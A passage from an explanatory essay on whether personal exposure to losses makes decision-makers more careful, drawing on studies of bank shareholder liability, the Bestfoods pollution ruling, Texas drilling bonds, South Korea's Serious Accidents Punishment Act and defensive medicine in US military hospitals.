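| Who gains or loses | Success (10%) | Failure (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, single liability | +$70 | $0 | +$7 |
| Creditors, single liability | $0 | −$10 | −$9 |
| Shareholders, double liability | +$70 | −$10 | −$2 |
| Creditors, double liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |

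The shareholders want the project under single liability but should refuse it under double liability, because they then bear its full cost. This holds only if they actually pay. In the 1870s, regulators collected only 41% of what they demanded from the shareholders of failed national banks. If the shareholders in the example expected to pay $4.10 of the $10, the project would still earn them about $3.30 on average.

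Having more capital has a similar effect. If the bank had assets of $60 and the same $30 of debt, its shareholders would lose the whole $10 when the project failed, even under single liability. In 1873, New England's national banks had about $2.10 of assets for each dollar of capital, so they would have had to lose nearly half their assets to wipe out the owners' stake. Becht and colleagues put the typical modern ratio at about ten to one, so losing a tenth of the assets would wipe it out. Thin capital and single liability may therefore explain why managers' share ownership had different effects in different periods. Calomiris and Carlson found that in the banking crisis of 1893, when banks had more capital and shareholders had double liability, banks were less likely to fail if their managers owned more shares.

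The incentive to take bad bets is strongest close to failure, when shareholders have little left to lose. Economists call taking such bets *gambling for resurrection*. Becht and colleagues describe an American mortgage lender, New Century, using a study by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar. After interest rates began to rise in 2004 and strained its loans, the company moved heavily into interest-only loans, which were even more sensitive to house prices. It also raised the share of profits it paid to shareholders from 5% to 90%, although a struggling lender would normally need to keep that money.

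It isn't clear how common this behaviour is. Koudijs and colleagues list three studies that found evidence of owners and managers shifting risk onto creditors and four that found none. Becht and colleagues mention research in which fragile Italian banks reduced their risk during crises, but question whether it measured the right kind of risk. Managers of a failing bank may fear for their careers, which gives them a reason for caution that outside shareholders don't have.

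After 2008, many regulators required banks to pay bonuses partly in shares that executives could not sell for several years, which makes it harder to cash out early. Becht and colleagues argue that this does nothing about the imbalance between gains and losses, since a share that a banker must hold for five years still rewards risk. They point to Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023 even though it had deferred pay, provisions for reclaiming bonuses and more capital than the rules required. The example shows that deferral isn't enough, but a single failure can't establish their further claim that share-based pay made matters worse.

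Pay that resembles a loan to the company should have the opposite effect. An executive who is owed a fixed pension could lose it if the company failed, but gains nothing extra from a successful gamble. Koudijs and colleagues cite a study of non-financial companies by Wei and Yermack (2011), which examined share and bond prices when American firms had to disclose how much of this pay they owed their chief executives. Where the amounts were large, share prices fell and bond prices rose, so investors apparently expected those executives to take less risk.

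Removing shareholders' influence doesn't by itself make a bank careful. Germany's state-owned regional banks had political appointees on their boards, many with little knowledge of finance. Hau and Thum found that these banks' losses in 2007–2008 were three times as large as those of private banks. Becht and colleagues conclude that the boards approved risks they did not understand.

### Keeping part of what one sells

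A lender that sells its loans passes the risk of default to the buyer, so it has less reason to check the borrowers. After 2008, American and European regulators required many firms that bundle loans for sale to keep part of the risk, typically 5%. That share is small, and because it falls on the firm, the employee who selects the loans may bear none of it.

A century ago, a Dutch bank, the Nederlandsche Handel-Maatschappij, went further by exposing its senior staff to losses individually. The bank sold new issues of shares and bonds for companies and governments, and promised to buy whatever investors didn't want. About 40% of the issues failed to sell out. The bank's president, directors and secretary each guaranteed part of its commitment with their own money. In 1918 the secretary, whose basic salary was 8,000 guilders, had to spend 5,000 on a single failed issue.

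*Bankers' Skin-in-the-game and Bank Risk-Taking* (Mulder and Koudijs, 2024) studied 241 issues from 1919 to 1930 that the bank led. The personal guarantees rose in steps with the size of the bank's commitment, so a banker could have quite different amounts at stake in two issues of nearly the same size. The average personal guarantee was about 22,400 guilders above a step and about 17,700 below it, and 68% of issues above a step succeeded, compared with 51% below. The researchers estimate that an extra 8,000 guilders of personal guarantee raised investors' orders by 23 percentage points of the amount on offer.

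Mulder and Koudijs conclude that bankers with more at stake chose better issues. The bankers may also have worked harder to sell the issues they had, which would have protected their own money without making the securities any safer for buyers. There is only thin evidence that they chose better companies. Companies with larger personal guarantees behind them were somewhat older, but they did not have clearly lower debts or larger reserves. The bank may also have kept its commitment just below a step when an issue looked doubtful, although the numbers of issues above and below the steps were almost equal.

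Unlike bank shares, the Dutch guarantees could lose a banker money on a particular decision even while the bank prospered. The loss also came as soon as an issue failed to sell, whereas a bad mortgage can take years to default. That is far longer than the delay that weakened the Indian loan officers' incentives.

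## Do companies cause more harm when their owners are shielded from the bill?

The Dutch bankers lost their own money when an issue failed. In most industries, a company pays first for the harm it causes, and limited liability protects its owners. The owner is often another company. A chemical group may put each plant in a separate subsidiary, so that if one plant contaminates the ground, the subsidiary is liable for the clean-up and the parent company risks only its stake.

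Cleaning up one of the worst contaminated sites in the United States costs about $43 million on average. If a subsidiary with $10 million in assets contaminates such a site, a parent that isn't liable for the rest bears at most 23% of the cost. This is another case of the judgment-proof problem, but here the parent can also choose how few assets the subsidiary holds.

Research on this question mostly measures the exposure of companies and their owners. The managers who run the plants may have much more or much less at stake.

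### The Bestfoods ruling

Superfund, an American law passed in 1980, lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even after the sites have closed. The "owners or operators" of a site are liable, but Congress did not specify when a parent company counts as the operator of its subsidiary's plant. Federal appeals courts, which each cover a group of states, disagreed. Some held a parent liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary, and others only if it used that power, for example by taking part in daily operations. The remaining courts applied ordinary company law, under which a parent pays only if it has abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud.

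In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the two broader tests. From then on, a parent company that had not abused the corporate form was liable only if it had run the polluting facility itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors or approving its budget wasn't enough. The ruling protected parent companies in states where courts had used the broader tests, and changed little elsewhere.

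Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They studied the toxic emissions that subsidiaries of 6,953 parent companies reported to the EPA from 1994 to 2003. About half the plants were in states where the ruling gave parents new protection. Because a plant's location determined which test applied, the researchers could compare plants with the same parent. For example, a company with one plant in California and one in Ohio gained protection only for the California plant.

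### More pollution without more production

In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution at the affected plants rose by 5–9% relative to the others. The increase was about 17% at plants whose parent companies were listed on a stock exchange. Pollution from chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as pollution from other chemicals.

Pollution in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1998. Plants with no parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, did not change their emissions. Air and water pollution, which Superfund clean-ups rarely cover, did not clearly change either. These checks make it unlikely that some other event in the affected states caused the increase.

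The plants also did less to prevent pollution. In an average year, companies reported a waste-reducing change to the production process, such as modified equipment, for about 5% of the chemicals they used at each plant. The ruling lowered that rate by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points but had no visible effect on operating practices such as maintenance schedules and record-keeping. Output hardly changed and employment did not rise, so the extra pollution apparently came from weaker controls rather than busier plants.

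The 5–9% figure is less exact than it looks. Nearly nine in ten records show no ground pollution, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, warn against reading such estimates as percentages, because the estimates can change with the unit of measurement. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, re-analysed data from six studies, including this one, with a method that needs no such adjustment. The estimates changed substantially in all six and switched sign in three. This leaves the size of the pollution increase, and to some extent its direction, in doubt, but it doesn't refute the result, because Capponi and Qu show that the alternative method isn't always better.

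The fall in pollution control doesn't have this problem, because Akey and Appel recorded whether a plant had made a change. They also found that plants with listed parents became about 3 percentage points more likely to report any ground pollution for a given chemical, compared with an average of 16%. For all subsidiaries together, the increase was only 0.8 points and not reliably significant, so the evidence is strongest for listed companies.

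### Why finances mattered

A solvent subsidiary pays for its own clean-ups, whatever the law requires of its parent. So if the ruling caused the extra pollution, the increase should have come mainly from subsidiaries that might be unable to pay. Consistent with this, Akey and Appel found that emissions rose and pollution control fell at subsidiaries that were slower than average to pay their suppliers. Emissions did not rise at the more punctual half.

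The estimated effect on emissions also varied with the parent's finances. It was about four times as large for parents already paying for environmental clean-ups, and about three times as large for those closer to financial distress. Such companies may have cut pollution control to save cash for more urgent bills. They also had less to lose from a future disaster, much like the banks that gambled for resurrection. The researchers advise caution about these estimates because the affected and unaffected plants within these groups differed in other ways.

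The ruling may also have weakened subsidiaries' finances. The proportion with a high-risk credit score rose by about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Parents may have left less money in their subsidiaries once the law no longer made them pay for a subsidiary's insolvency. Dirtier plants may also have run into more fines and clean-up costs.

Investors seem to have valued the protection. Around the time the Supreme Court heard the case, shares in parent companies with many affected plants gained roughly 1% relative to those of other parents. They did not gain further when the Court announced its decision, perhaps because the hearing had already made the result fairly clear.

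### Texas drillers and compulsory bonds

Texas moved in the opposite direction in 2001, when its legislature required every oil and gas producer to have a bond or insurance against environmental costs. Until then, many small producers had little money to pay for any damage they caused. When an operator goes out of business without plugging a well, the "orphan" well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied how the requirement changed the industry. The paper's online appendix gives a rough estimate of about $120,000 for the average damage from an orphan well, mostly from the risk to groundwater. By comparison, two-fifths of Texas operators had annual revenue below about $86,000.

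A bond commits a third party to pay if the operator doesn't, which gives that party a reason to check who it is covering. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based their premiums on a driller's finances and safety record. This pricing comes close to the condition under which Shavell's model supports compulsory insurance. A driller with a poor record paid more each year, even if it never had an accident large enough to bankrupt it.

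The rule took effect for each company when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare companies that already needed a bond with similar companies that didn't yet. Small producers' output fell by about 5% when the rule began to apply to them.

Many small companies left the industry. Among the smallest fifth of established producers, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%. Good wells mostly went to new operators. About 13% of the most productive leases (drilling sites) held by smaller companies changed hands that year, compared with 4% in the surrounding years.

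The environmental record improved considerably:

| Outcome | Change across Texas |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among companies that left the industry | −65% |
| Violations of rules on water protection and well plugging | −25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells) per active drilling rig | −69% |

Boomhower checked the results against neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such change. With that comparison, the fall in blowouts shrinks to 51%, and the fall in the share of departing companies that left orphan wells is about the same. The blowout records don't reliably identify the operator, so they can't show whether small companies accounted for the improvement.

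These figures combine two effects. Some drillers became more careful, while others with poor records sold their wells or closed. Even the fall in orphan wells may partly reflect the loss of weaker companies, because Boomhower compared companies that left before the rule was fully in force with companies that left afterwards, when many of the weakest had already gone. Both effects are good for people who live near the wells, but the 65% fall doesn't measure how much more careful a given driller becomes when exposed to the cost.

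The exposure was also incomplete, since bonds covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015 (Pulitzer Center, 2021). By May 2026 the bill for orphan wells had reached a record $202 million, and taxpayers were bearing a growing part of it (Cowan, 2026, *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*). Deeper wells and higher prices contributed to the increase, so the record bill doesn't mean the 2001 law had no effect. It does suggest that bonds have to rise with clean-up costs.

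### Passing dangerous work to someone else

Texas regulators made it harder for a company to escape liability by being small. Where no such rule exists, greater liability can encourage large companies to pass dangerous work to small ones. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Allied supplied the raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and fumes from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32. Alberini and Austin (1999) describe the case in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* and note that Allied was illegally discharging Kepone into the same river as Life Sciences.

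*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examined whether employers commonly avoid liability by moving hazardous work into separate companies. It focused on substances that make workers ill many years after exposure. The delay gives an employer time to make the move, and the separate company may have few assets or no longer exist when the claims arrive. Using data on new American companies from 1967 to 1980, the paper linked the stricter liability of the early 1970s to the entry of small corporations into risky industries. The pattern fits the paper's theory, but the number of new companies doesn't show how many took over dangerous work from a larger one.

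Later evidence on spills is mixed. Between 1987 and 1995, some American states held polluters strictly liable for clean-ups, while others used negligence rules. Alberini and Austin found that states with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison can make the policy look harmful. Once they allowed for this, they found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills. They also found signs that small companies were doing more of the risky work. In a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, they conclude that small companies may have specialised in riskier processes, although their number had not necessarily grown.

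A company can get a similar shield by using a contractor's workers on its own premises. In *Outsourcing Workplace Safety*, Ha (2021) studied a 2017 South Korean reform that made large manufacturers responsible for monitoring and reporting the safety of contract workers who shared a site with their own employees. It also gave contract workers grounds to sue the manufacturers over poor monitoring. The reform applied to sites with more than 500 workers, so Ha compared 122 sites just above that size with 176 just below it.

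The larger sites cut their use of contract workers by roughly 14% to 18%. They did not hire enough direct employees to replace them, and their existing production staff worked 2.8% longer hours. Injuries fell by 0.46 per 10,000 workers and deaths by 0.09. The 122 larger sites had roughly 70,000 workers, so this would be a drop of about three injuries and less than one death. A few accidents could therefore change the result considerably.

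Ha concludes that companies had been using contract workers to avoid responsibility for safety. The reductions were larger in risky industries and at companies short of finance, which supports this. But the reform also led the authorities to name the company where an injured contract worker had been working. Before that, the public often couldn't tell who the ultimate employer was. Companies may therefore have responded partly to protect their reputations.

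### Does liability deter useful investment?

The Bestfoods evidence gives little support to the common objection that wider liability makes owners abandon valuable projects as well as dangerous ones. If the threat of clean-up costs had been holding back production, plants should have produced more once their parents gained protection, and they didn't. A likely reason is that pollution control often requires a large one-off purchase, which doesn't make each additional unit of output more expensive. Harms whose cost rises with output could affect production more. The study covers existing plants, so it leaves out factories that companies decided not to build. Akey and Appel do not claim to show whether society gained or lost overall.

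In Texas, most of the production that small companies gave up moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, but Boomhower argues that the damage from these wells may have exceeded the benefits. If so, the lost output was a sign that the rule was working. That judgement depends on uncertain estimates of environmental damage.

The Korean results are less reassuring, because the reform seems to have made work safer partly by removing some of the jobs it was meant to protect. Total employment at the affected sites fell by 1.3%. The companies' profitability dropped by 2.7 percentage points, and they cut capital spending. Extra safety spending was only about 0.1% of their assets, too little to explain the fall in profits. Losing cheap labour probably explains more of it, since Korean contract workers earned about half as much in wages and benefits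 as direct employees.

### Owners and managers

A subsidiary's local managers decide how to store a drum of solvent. They work within limits set by the parent company's executives, who choose the subsidiary's directors and approve its spending. A change in the parent's liability affects these people only if it changes their pay, their job security or the instructions they receive.

The closest evidence on individuals comes from executive pay. Akey and Appel found that after Bestfoods, pollution rose and pollution control fell at companies whose top executives earned more when the share price became more volatile. They found no significant change at companies where executives' pay depended less on volatility. Stock options create this kind of incentive, because the holder profits when the price rises sharply but doesn't have to pay when it falls. How strongly pay depended on the share price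 itself made no clear difference. This is consistent with 2008, when owning shares did not reliably make bank chief executives cautious. But companies that pay in options may differ in other ways, and the ruling did not change what any executive personally owed.

In Texas the distinction between owners and managers probably mattered less. A driller with revenue of $86,000 a year can hardly afford a separate manager, so the person who paid for the bond was often the one who decided whether to plug the well. The Texas results may therefore be a better guide than Bestfoods to the effects of personal exposure, at least for very small businesses. In a large company, shareholders can pay the whole bill for a disaster while the manager who caused it keeps their job and salary.

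## Does the threat of prison for chief executives make workplaces safer?

In April 2020 a fire at a half-built cold-storage warehouse in South Korea killed 38 workers. A similar fire had killed 40 in 2008. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) reports that the owner and builder received minimal penalties or none, because the dead worked for contractors. Public anger pushed parliament to pass the Serious Accidents Punishment Act in January 2021. It allows courts to imprison a chief executive when a worker dies, so the person who sets the safety budget can be punished as well as the company.

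The older safety law seldom punished chief executives. It penalized whoever had failed to take a required precaution, and companies had usually delegated precautions to site managers, plant managers or safety officers (Kim, 2024).

### Whom the Act exposes

The Act, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) gives in English, applies to businesses with at least five full-time employees. It holds responsible the person who represents the business and has general authority over it, or someone with equivalent charge of safety. That person must:

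- provide the staff and budget for a safety management system;
- take steps to stop an accident from happening again;
- carry out government orders to correct problems;
- make sure that the company can meet its duties under other safety laws.

Where the company controls the workplace, these duties also cover contractors' workers, at every level of subcontracting.

If an executive breaches a duty and a worker dies as a result, the executive faces at least one year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), or both. The company can also face a fine of up to 5 billion won and, if the breach was deliberate or grossly negligent, damages of up to five times the harm. A judge can choose the fine alone or suspend the prison sentence, so a convicted executive may not go to prison. To convict an executive, prosecutors have to show that the executive neglected a duty and that this led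 to the accident, which makes the Act closer to a negligence standard than to strict liability.

Workplaces with 50 or more staff came under the Act on 27 January 2022, along with construction projects worth at least 5 billion won. Smaller ones followed two years later. The second step covered more workplaces, adding about 830,000, according to Asia Business Daily's *8.3 Million Jobs at 830,000 Small Businesses at Risk*. Moon reported in *80% of Companies with Major Accidents Last Year Applied Legal Grace Period* that workplaces with fewer than 50 staff made up 80% of the 671 that had serious accidents in a labour ministry list from before the Act took effect.

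### Deaths before and after

For two years, then, the law threatened the heads of larger firms but not smaller ones. In 2026 Park, Woo and Lee published a difference-in-differences study of this period in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, using national accident statistics for 2017 to 2023. They found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths at the firms the Act covered, compared with smaller firms. Rates of occupational disease did fall significantly in construction.

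The comparison could have missed a real effect. Small firms knew from January 2021 that the Act would apply to them in three years, so some may have begun to prepare. The Act already protected the employees of a 20-person contractor who worked inside a large factory, but if the national statistics record their accidents under the contractor's size, the study counts them as uncovered. Both problems would make any effect of the Act look smaller. Deaths are also rare enough that two years of data can't rule out a modest improvement.

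The result for disease is hard to interpret. Some occupational diseases, such as cancers, take many years to develop, so better prevention could hardly have reduced them by 2023. The number of heat or poisoning cases could change faster, but so could the number of claims. A study that tests several outcomes in several industries may also find one significant result by chance.

Korean workplaces often avoid reporting injuries, partly to escape punishment, according to *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*. A harsher law could therefore reduce reported injuries without preventing any. Deaths are a better test than injury figures because they are harder to hide.

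The National Assembly Research Service, which advises the Korean parliament, reviewed the Act in August 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*, the service's director said that deaths had clearly fallen only at workplaces with 5 to 49 staff. That fall is hard to credit to the Act, because those workplaces were the last to come under it.

Workplace deaths across the country fell from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023. According to *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*, the labour ministry said the fall came largely from firms with fewer than 50 staff, whose owners did not yet face prosecution under the Act. The ministry also cited a slump in building and wider use of risk assessments.

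The slump could explain much of the fall in construction deaths. The number of construction projects started each year fell by more than a quarter between 2022 and 2024, according to Bizhankook, a Korean business news site. Deaths in construction fell by 19%, from 341 to 276, while employment fell by less than 3%. Deaths therefore fell per worker but not per project started. Which measure is better depends on whether builders kept their staff on when there was less dangerous work to do, which the totals don't show.

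Deaths at work were also falling long before the Act. By Kang's figures, the rate fell from 7.86 per 100,000 workers in 2011 to 4.31 in 2021, or about 6% a year. The 7% fall in 2023 is close to what that trend would have produced without the Act, though the 2023 figure is based on a different way of counting deaths.

The Act may have made small firms safer from 2024. The owner of a ten-person workshop often directs the work personally, as the small Texas drillers probably did, so an owner who fears punishment can change how the work is done the same day. Most deaths also occur at small firms, which makes a real fall easier to detect there. But the Act can't explain what happened in 2023 unless owners were already responding to a threat that was still a year away.

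The Act had no visible early effect at the largest builders. Asia Business Daily's *113 Workers Die from Industrial Accidents at Top 10 Construction Companies* reports that 113 workers died at the ten biggest between 2020 and 2024, and that deaths did not decline after the Act took effect. Another 16 workers died in the first seven months of 2025. These companies had the money to improve safety, and many of their projects were covered as soon as the Act took effect.

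### How often executives go to prison

Perhaps the threat has been too weak to test the idea properly. The research service found that 917 of 1,252 cases under the Act, or 73%, were still unresolved. Courts had suspended 85.7% of sentences, compared with 36.5% in criminal cases generally. A suspended sentence keeps offenders out of prison unless they reoffend. Courts also acquitted 10.7% of defendants, about three times the usual rate.

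Sentences are no harsher in newer figures. *Nine in Ten Get Suspended Sentences Even When People Die* (Jang, 2026) reports court data on 228 defendants, including companies, whom trial courts had judged by June 2026. The courts imposed 107 prison terms and suspended 98 of them. Nine people had to serve their terms, fewer than one for every hundred cases the research service had counted a year earlier, though more may be jailed as courts clear the backlog. Of 85 executives whose convictions were final, three went to prison. The average fine on a company was 98 million won, about 2% of the maximum.

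Repeated deaths at a company don't necessarily send its chief executive to prison. On 24 November 2026 a court sentenced the former chief executive of the steelmaker SeAH Besteel to two years in prison, suspended for three, after five workers had died at its Gunsan plant since the Act took effect. In *Suspended Sentence for Former SeAH Besteel Chief*, Kim Dong-wook (2026) expects the case to prolong the argument over whether the Act works.

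A rough calculation shows how much the rarity of prison terms matters. Suppose a chief executive dreads prison as much as losing 2 billion won, and 1% of fatal accidents lead to a prison term. A safety programme that cuts the yearly chance of a fatal accident from 10% to 5% reduces the executive's expected loss by only 1 million won a year. If every fatal accident led to prison, the reduction would be 100 million won a year.

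Executives' personal exposure is greater than the prison figures alone indicate, because an investigation, a trial and a criminal record are also unpleasant. The company pays for the safety programme, so even a small personal threat might be enough to get an executive to approve it, as long as nothing cheaper would protect the executive just as well.

### The Aricell fire

The best-known prison sentence under the Act followed a fire that killed 23 workers, 18 of them foreigners, at a lithium battery factory in Hwaseong on 24 June 2024. A district court sentenced Park Soon-kwan, chief executive of the manufacturer, Aricell, to 15 years in prison. An appeals court cut this to four years, and the Supreme Court upheld the shorter term on 20 October 2026. Park's son, a senior executive, had his 15-year sentence reduced to seven years. The company must pay a fine of 800 million won.

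Jung (2026), in *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners*, attributes the reductions to the appeals court overturning some of the charges and taking account of compensation settlements with the bereaved families. Paying a settlement can evidently shorten a prison term. That may be good for the families, who might otherwise wait years for payment, but it also weakens the threat of prison for executives who can afford to settle, or whose companies can.

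Four years is still a heavy penalty, and other executives will have noticed it. But it became final only in October 2026, so it can't have influenced any of the evaluations.

### "Bulletproof documents"

An executive who fears prosecution can try to prevent accidents or prepare a defence. In March 2022, less than six weeks after the Act took effect, a worker told Asia Business Daily that everyone on site was busy preparing "bulletproof documents" for the boss. A safety manager at a construction site said that only the paperwork had increased. The article, *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss*, also reported that law firms were basing their defence strategies on the need to prove a link between management's failings and the accident.

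These are a few complaints from the first weeks, when companies had an obvious reason to put their files in order. They don't show how much effort went into paperwork later, or whether it displaced other safety work. But executives plausibly have an incentive to favor paperwork, because they can finish a file in a month and show it to a judge. A safer production line may take years to build, and nobody can identify the accidents it prevents.

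The legal background may make the problem worse. The Act's British model leaves managers to design a safety system that suits their workplace, and the research institute of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (2025) says the Act adopted this approach. Kang says Korean law instead sets detailed rules and punishes employers who break them. *Policy Report on Reforming Korea's Occupational Safety and Health System* (Jun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines such regulation as judging a company by whether it took the prescribed steps. A company used to this may treat a new duty to manage risk as another set of forms to fill in.

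The Aricell case illustrates the weakness of detailed rules. Rescuers found 21 of the 23 victims in a second-floor work area, where partitions and a temporary wall stood between them and the exit. But the appeals court acquitted the chief executive's son of the charges about emergency exits, because the regulations required an exit for each building, not each floor. The courts also found that Aricell's risk assessment rules did not properly consider the danger of lithium exploding. A competent assessment might have led someone to move the partitions, so more paperwork isn't always wasted effort.

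Companies may since have shifted towards prevention. Edaily's *Companies Changed as Punishment for CEOs Grew* (2026) reports that safety budgets have grown faster than research budgets, after years in which many companies spent more on legal defence and compensation than on preventing accidents. This growth suggests that executives are responding to the threat, although the money can pay for consultants and paperwork as well as guard rails. It may also come from other worthwhile projects. According to Asia Business Daily, a study by Kyunghyun Kim and Sungmin Seo in the *Journal of Asian Economics* found that the Act's short-term costs and uncertainty may discourage companies from long-term environmental and social investment.

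### Executives' control over the work

Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, use game theory, the mathematics of how people respond to one another's choices, to show that making employers and executives more responsible doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. They find that the result depends on how much control employers and executives have over workers.

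The simple model of care supports the same conclusion, since exposure gives nobody a reason to pay for precautions that don't work. A chief executive in Seoul can buy harnesses for every site but can't see whether a subcontractor's crew that is behind schedule is wearing them. If the crew isn't, neither the purchase nor the threat of prison makes them safer.

This objection has limits. The Act's duties concern staff, budgets and systems, which chief executives control, and don't require them to supervise each worker. Chief executives can also change deadlines or hire fewer subcontractors. The fall in injuries after the 2017 Korean reform that Ha studied suggests that companies can also influence contracted-out work, at least when it takes place on their own premises.

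### The fall in 2026

Deaths fell sharply in 2026. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) reports the labour ministry's figures for the first nine months of each year, which are shown below.

| January–September | Deaths | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 | Act covers larger workplaces |
| 2023 | 459 | |
| 2024 | 443 | Act extends to 5–49 staff |
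| 2025 | 457 | |
| 2026 | 366 | Stricter inspections |

Deaths fell by similar proportions at workplaces with fewer than 50 staff (19%) and at larger ones (21%), although the Act had covered the larger ones for two years longer. Courts had not become noticeably tougher. Both facts make it less likely that the Act simply needed more time to work, even though the fall in deaths is roughly what a delayed effect might look like.

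Officials credit inspections. According to Seoul Shinmun's *President Lee Praises Labour Minister* (2026), President Lee Jae-myung said the ministry and its inspectors had saved lives. He was praising his own government, and the totals aren't adjusted for changes in the amount of building work. Their explanation is still reasonable, because an inspector can find a missing guard rail before anyone falls, and an employer is much more likely to meet an inspector than to go to prison. Kang predicted in 2022 that the Act would reduce deaths somewhat, but that Korea would not approach European levels unless inspectors focused on the main causes of accidents instead of counting violations.

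Personal exposure may also have played a part. In *Mixed Fortunes on Deaths at Large Builders*, Kim Min-ji (2026) reports that deaths at the ten largest builders fell by more than 40% in the first half of 2026, although the article's inconsistent totals make the exact fall uncertain. Kim attributes the fall to government pressure and to safety chiefs at headquarters who shut down dangerous sites. A safety chief who can stop work has the control that Park and Hahn consider important.

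Researchers will struggle to separate these causes because the Act has covered every private business with five or more employees since January 2024. Only smaller businesses remain as a comparison group, and they are a poor guide to what would have happened at a shipyard without the Act.

### A penalty on profits

On 1 October 2026 parliament added a financial penalty for companies. If three or more workers die, the government can take up to 5% of the employer's operating profit. If 5% is less than 3 billion won, or the company has no profit, the limit is 3 billion won.

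Choi (2026), in *What Would the 5% Penalty Mean for Aricell and Anjun Industrial?*, applies the rule to two companies that had disastrous fires. Anjun Industrial, where 14 workers died in March 2026, made an operating profit of about 16.4 billion won the year before. Five per cent of that is 820 million won, so the 3 billion won limit would apply. It would also apply to Aricell, which in 2024 had revenue of only 2.6 billion won and an operating loss of 4.2 billion won. A company may be unable to pay a penalty larger than its annual revenue, which is one of the better arguments for threatening the executive personally.

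The new penalty will also rarely apply. In the ministry's most recent list of confirmed violations, Choi found only one workplace with three or more deaths between 2019 and 2023. Most fatal accidents kill one person, and the main threat in those cases is still a sentence under the 2021 Act. The Supreme Court's sentencing commission has discussed a draft guideline with a normal range of 18 months to four years for a death, and up to 15 years in the worst cases, but has not set a date for adopting it. Longer sentences would make little difference if judges continued to suspend nine in ten of them.

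### Britain and the United States

Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act punishes only companies, although prosecutors can charge individuals under other laws. Kang compares Korea's 4.31 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2021 with 1.46 in 2018 across the 15 older members of the European Union, which then included Britain. The gap is weak evidence of what the threat of prison does, because these countries also differ in their industries, their inspections and which deaths they count. Korea's workers' compensation system, for example, covers deaths for which the employer was not at fault.

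An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010. In 2015 a jury convicted the company's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and a judge imposed the maximum sentence of a year in prison. The charge didn't depend on the deaths, so American prosecutors could in principle bring such a case before anyone was hurt, whereas the Korean Act applies only after a serious accident. Punishing violations directly would also allow more frequent prosecutions, but one conviction can't show whether other mine executives became more careful.

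## Does exposure make doctors and health authorities more careful?

A doctor who fears a lawsuit can order another scan, just as a Korean executive who fears prosecution can ask for more paperwork. The scan may find a tumour, or it may do little except help show a court that the doctor was thorough. *Defensive medicine* means tests, procedures and referrals that doctors order to protect themselves from claims, and whose value to the patient is doubtful. In the model of care, defensive medicine is extra spending that barely lowers the chance of harm.

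Doctors can be exposed to the health risks they manage through lawsuits, or by falling ill and having to choose treatments for themselves. Politicians can catch the diseases they are supposed to control. The evidence on lawsuits is the strongest, because an odd feature of American military law created a natural experiment.

### Patients who could not sue

The US military runs hospitals on its bases for active-duty personnel, their families and retirees, and also pays civilian hospitals to treat some of them. Whether a patient can sue over negligent treatment depends on who the patient is and where the treatment takes place:

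| Patient | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate how doctors behave when patients can't sue them. Active-duty patients tend to be healthier than others, and military hospitals may differ from civilian ones, so the study used difference-in-differences. Suppose active-duty patients receive 9% less care on a base than in a civilian hospital, while family members, who can sue in both places, receive 4% less. The 4% reflects the difference between hospitals, and the remaining 5 percentage points reflect the doctors' immunity from lawsuits.

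The actual estimate of how much immunity reduced inpatient spending was also about 5%. Frakes and Gruber based it on data from about 2.45 million hospital stays between 2003 and 2013. Doctors saved mostly on diagnosis. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from an American economics research institute, reports a 22% fall in diagnostic testing.

Although patients received less care, the researchers found no evidence that immunity increased deaths, unplanned returns to hospital or other signs of poor treatment. These measures could miss some harm, though. Only about one patient in 200 died within 90 days, so a slight increase in deaths would be hard to detect, and a missed diagnosis may not cause problems for years.

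Patients may also have chosen their hospital for reasons connected with their illness. To address this, Frakes and Gruber used the closure of 15 military hospitals, which pushed some patients into civilian ones. In the affected areas, care for active-duty patients rose by 3% to 4% relative to other patients. This supports the main finding, but the increase seems too large for the number of patients who moved. The closures shifted only about 13 in every 100 active-duty stays to civilian hospitals. If each of those patients had received 5% more care, the average would have risen by less than 1%, so the closures may have changed something else as well.

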